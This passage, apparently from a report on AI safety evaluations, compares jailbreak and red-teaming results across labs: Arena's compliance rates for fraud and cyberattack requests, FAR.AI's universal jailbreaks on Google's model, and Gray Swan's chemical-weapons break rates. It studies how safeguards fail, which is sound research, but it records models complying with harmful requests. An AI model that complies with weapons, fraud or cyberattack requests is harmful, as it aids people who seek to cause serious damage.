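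Converting one of these numbers into another would require the outcome and prompt length of every attempt on every request. Even with that data, the requests would still differ, and a rate for chemical weapons requests is little help in predicting the rate for fraud requests. In Arena's test, the models complied with 18.9% of fraud requests but only 11.6% of cyberattack requests.

FAR.AI found universal jailbreaks on Google's model but none on OpenAI's, and Gray Swan later measured a chemical break rate about four times as high for Gemini 4 Neon as for GPT-6.2 Astra. Although the methods differed, together these results are some evidence that OpenAI's safeguards against weapons-related attacks were stronger than Google's in the second half of 2026. They aren't enough to predict which company's model would withstand more demonstrations.
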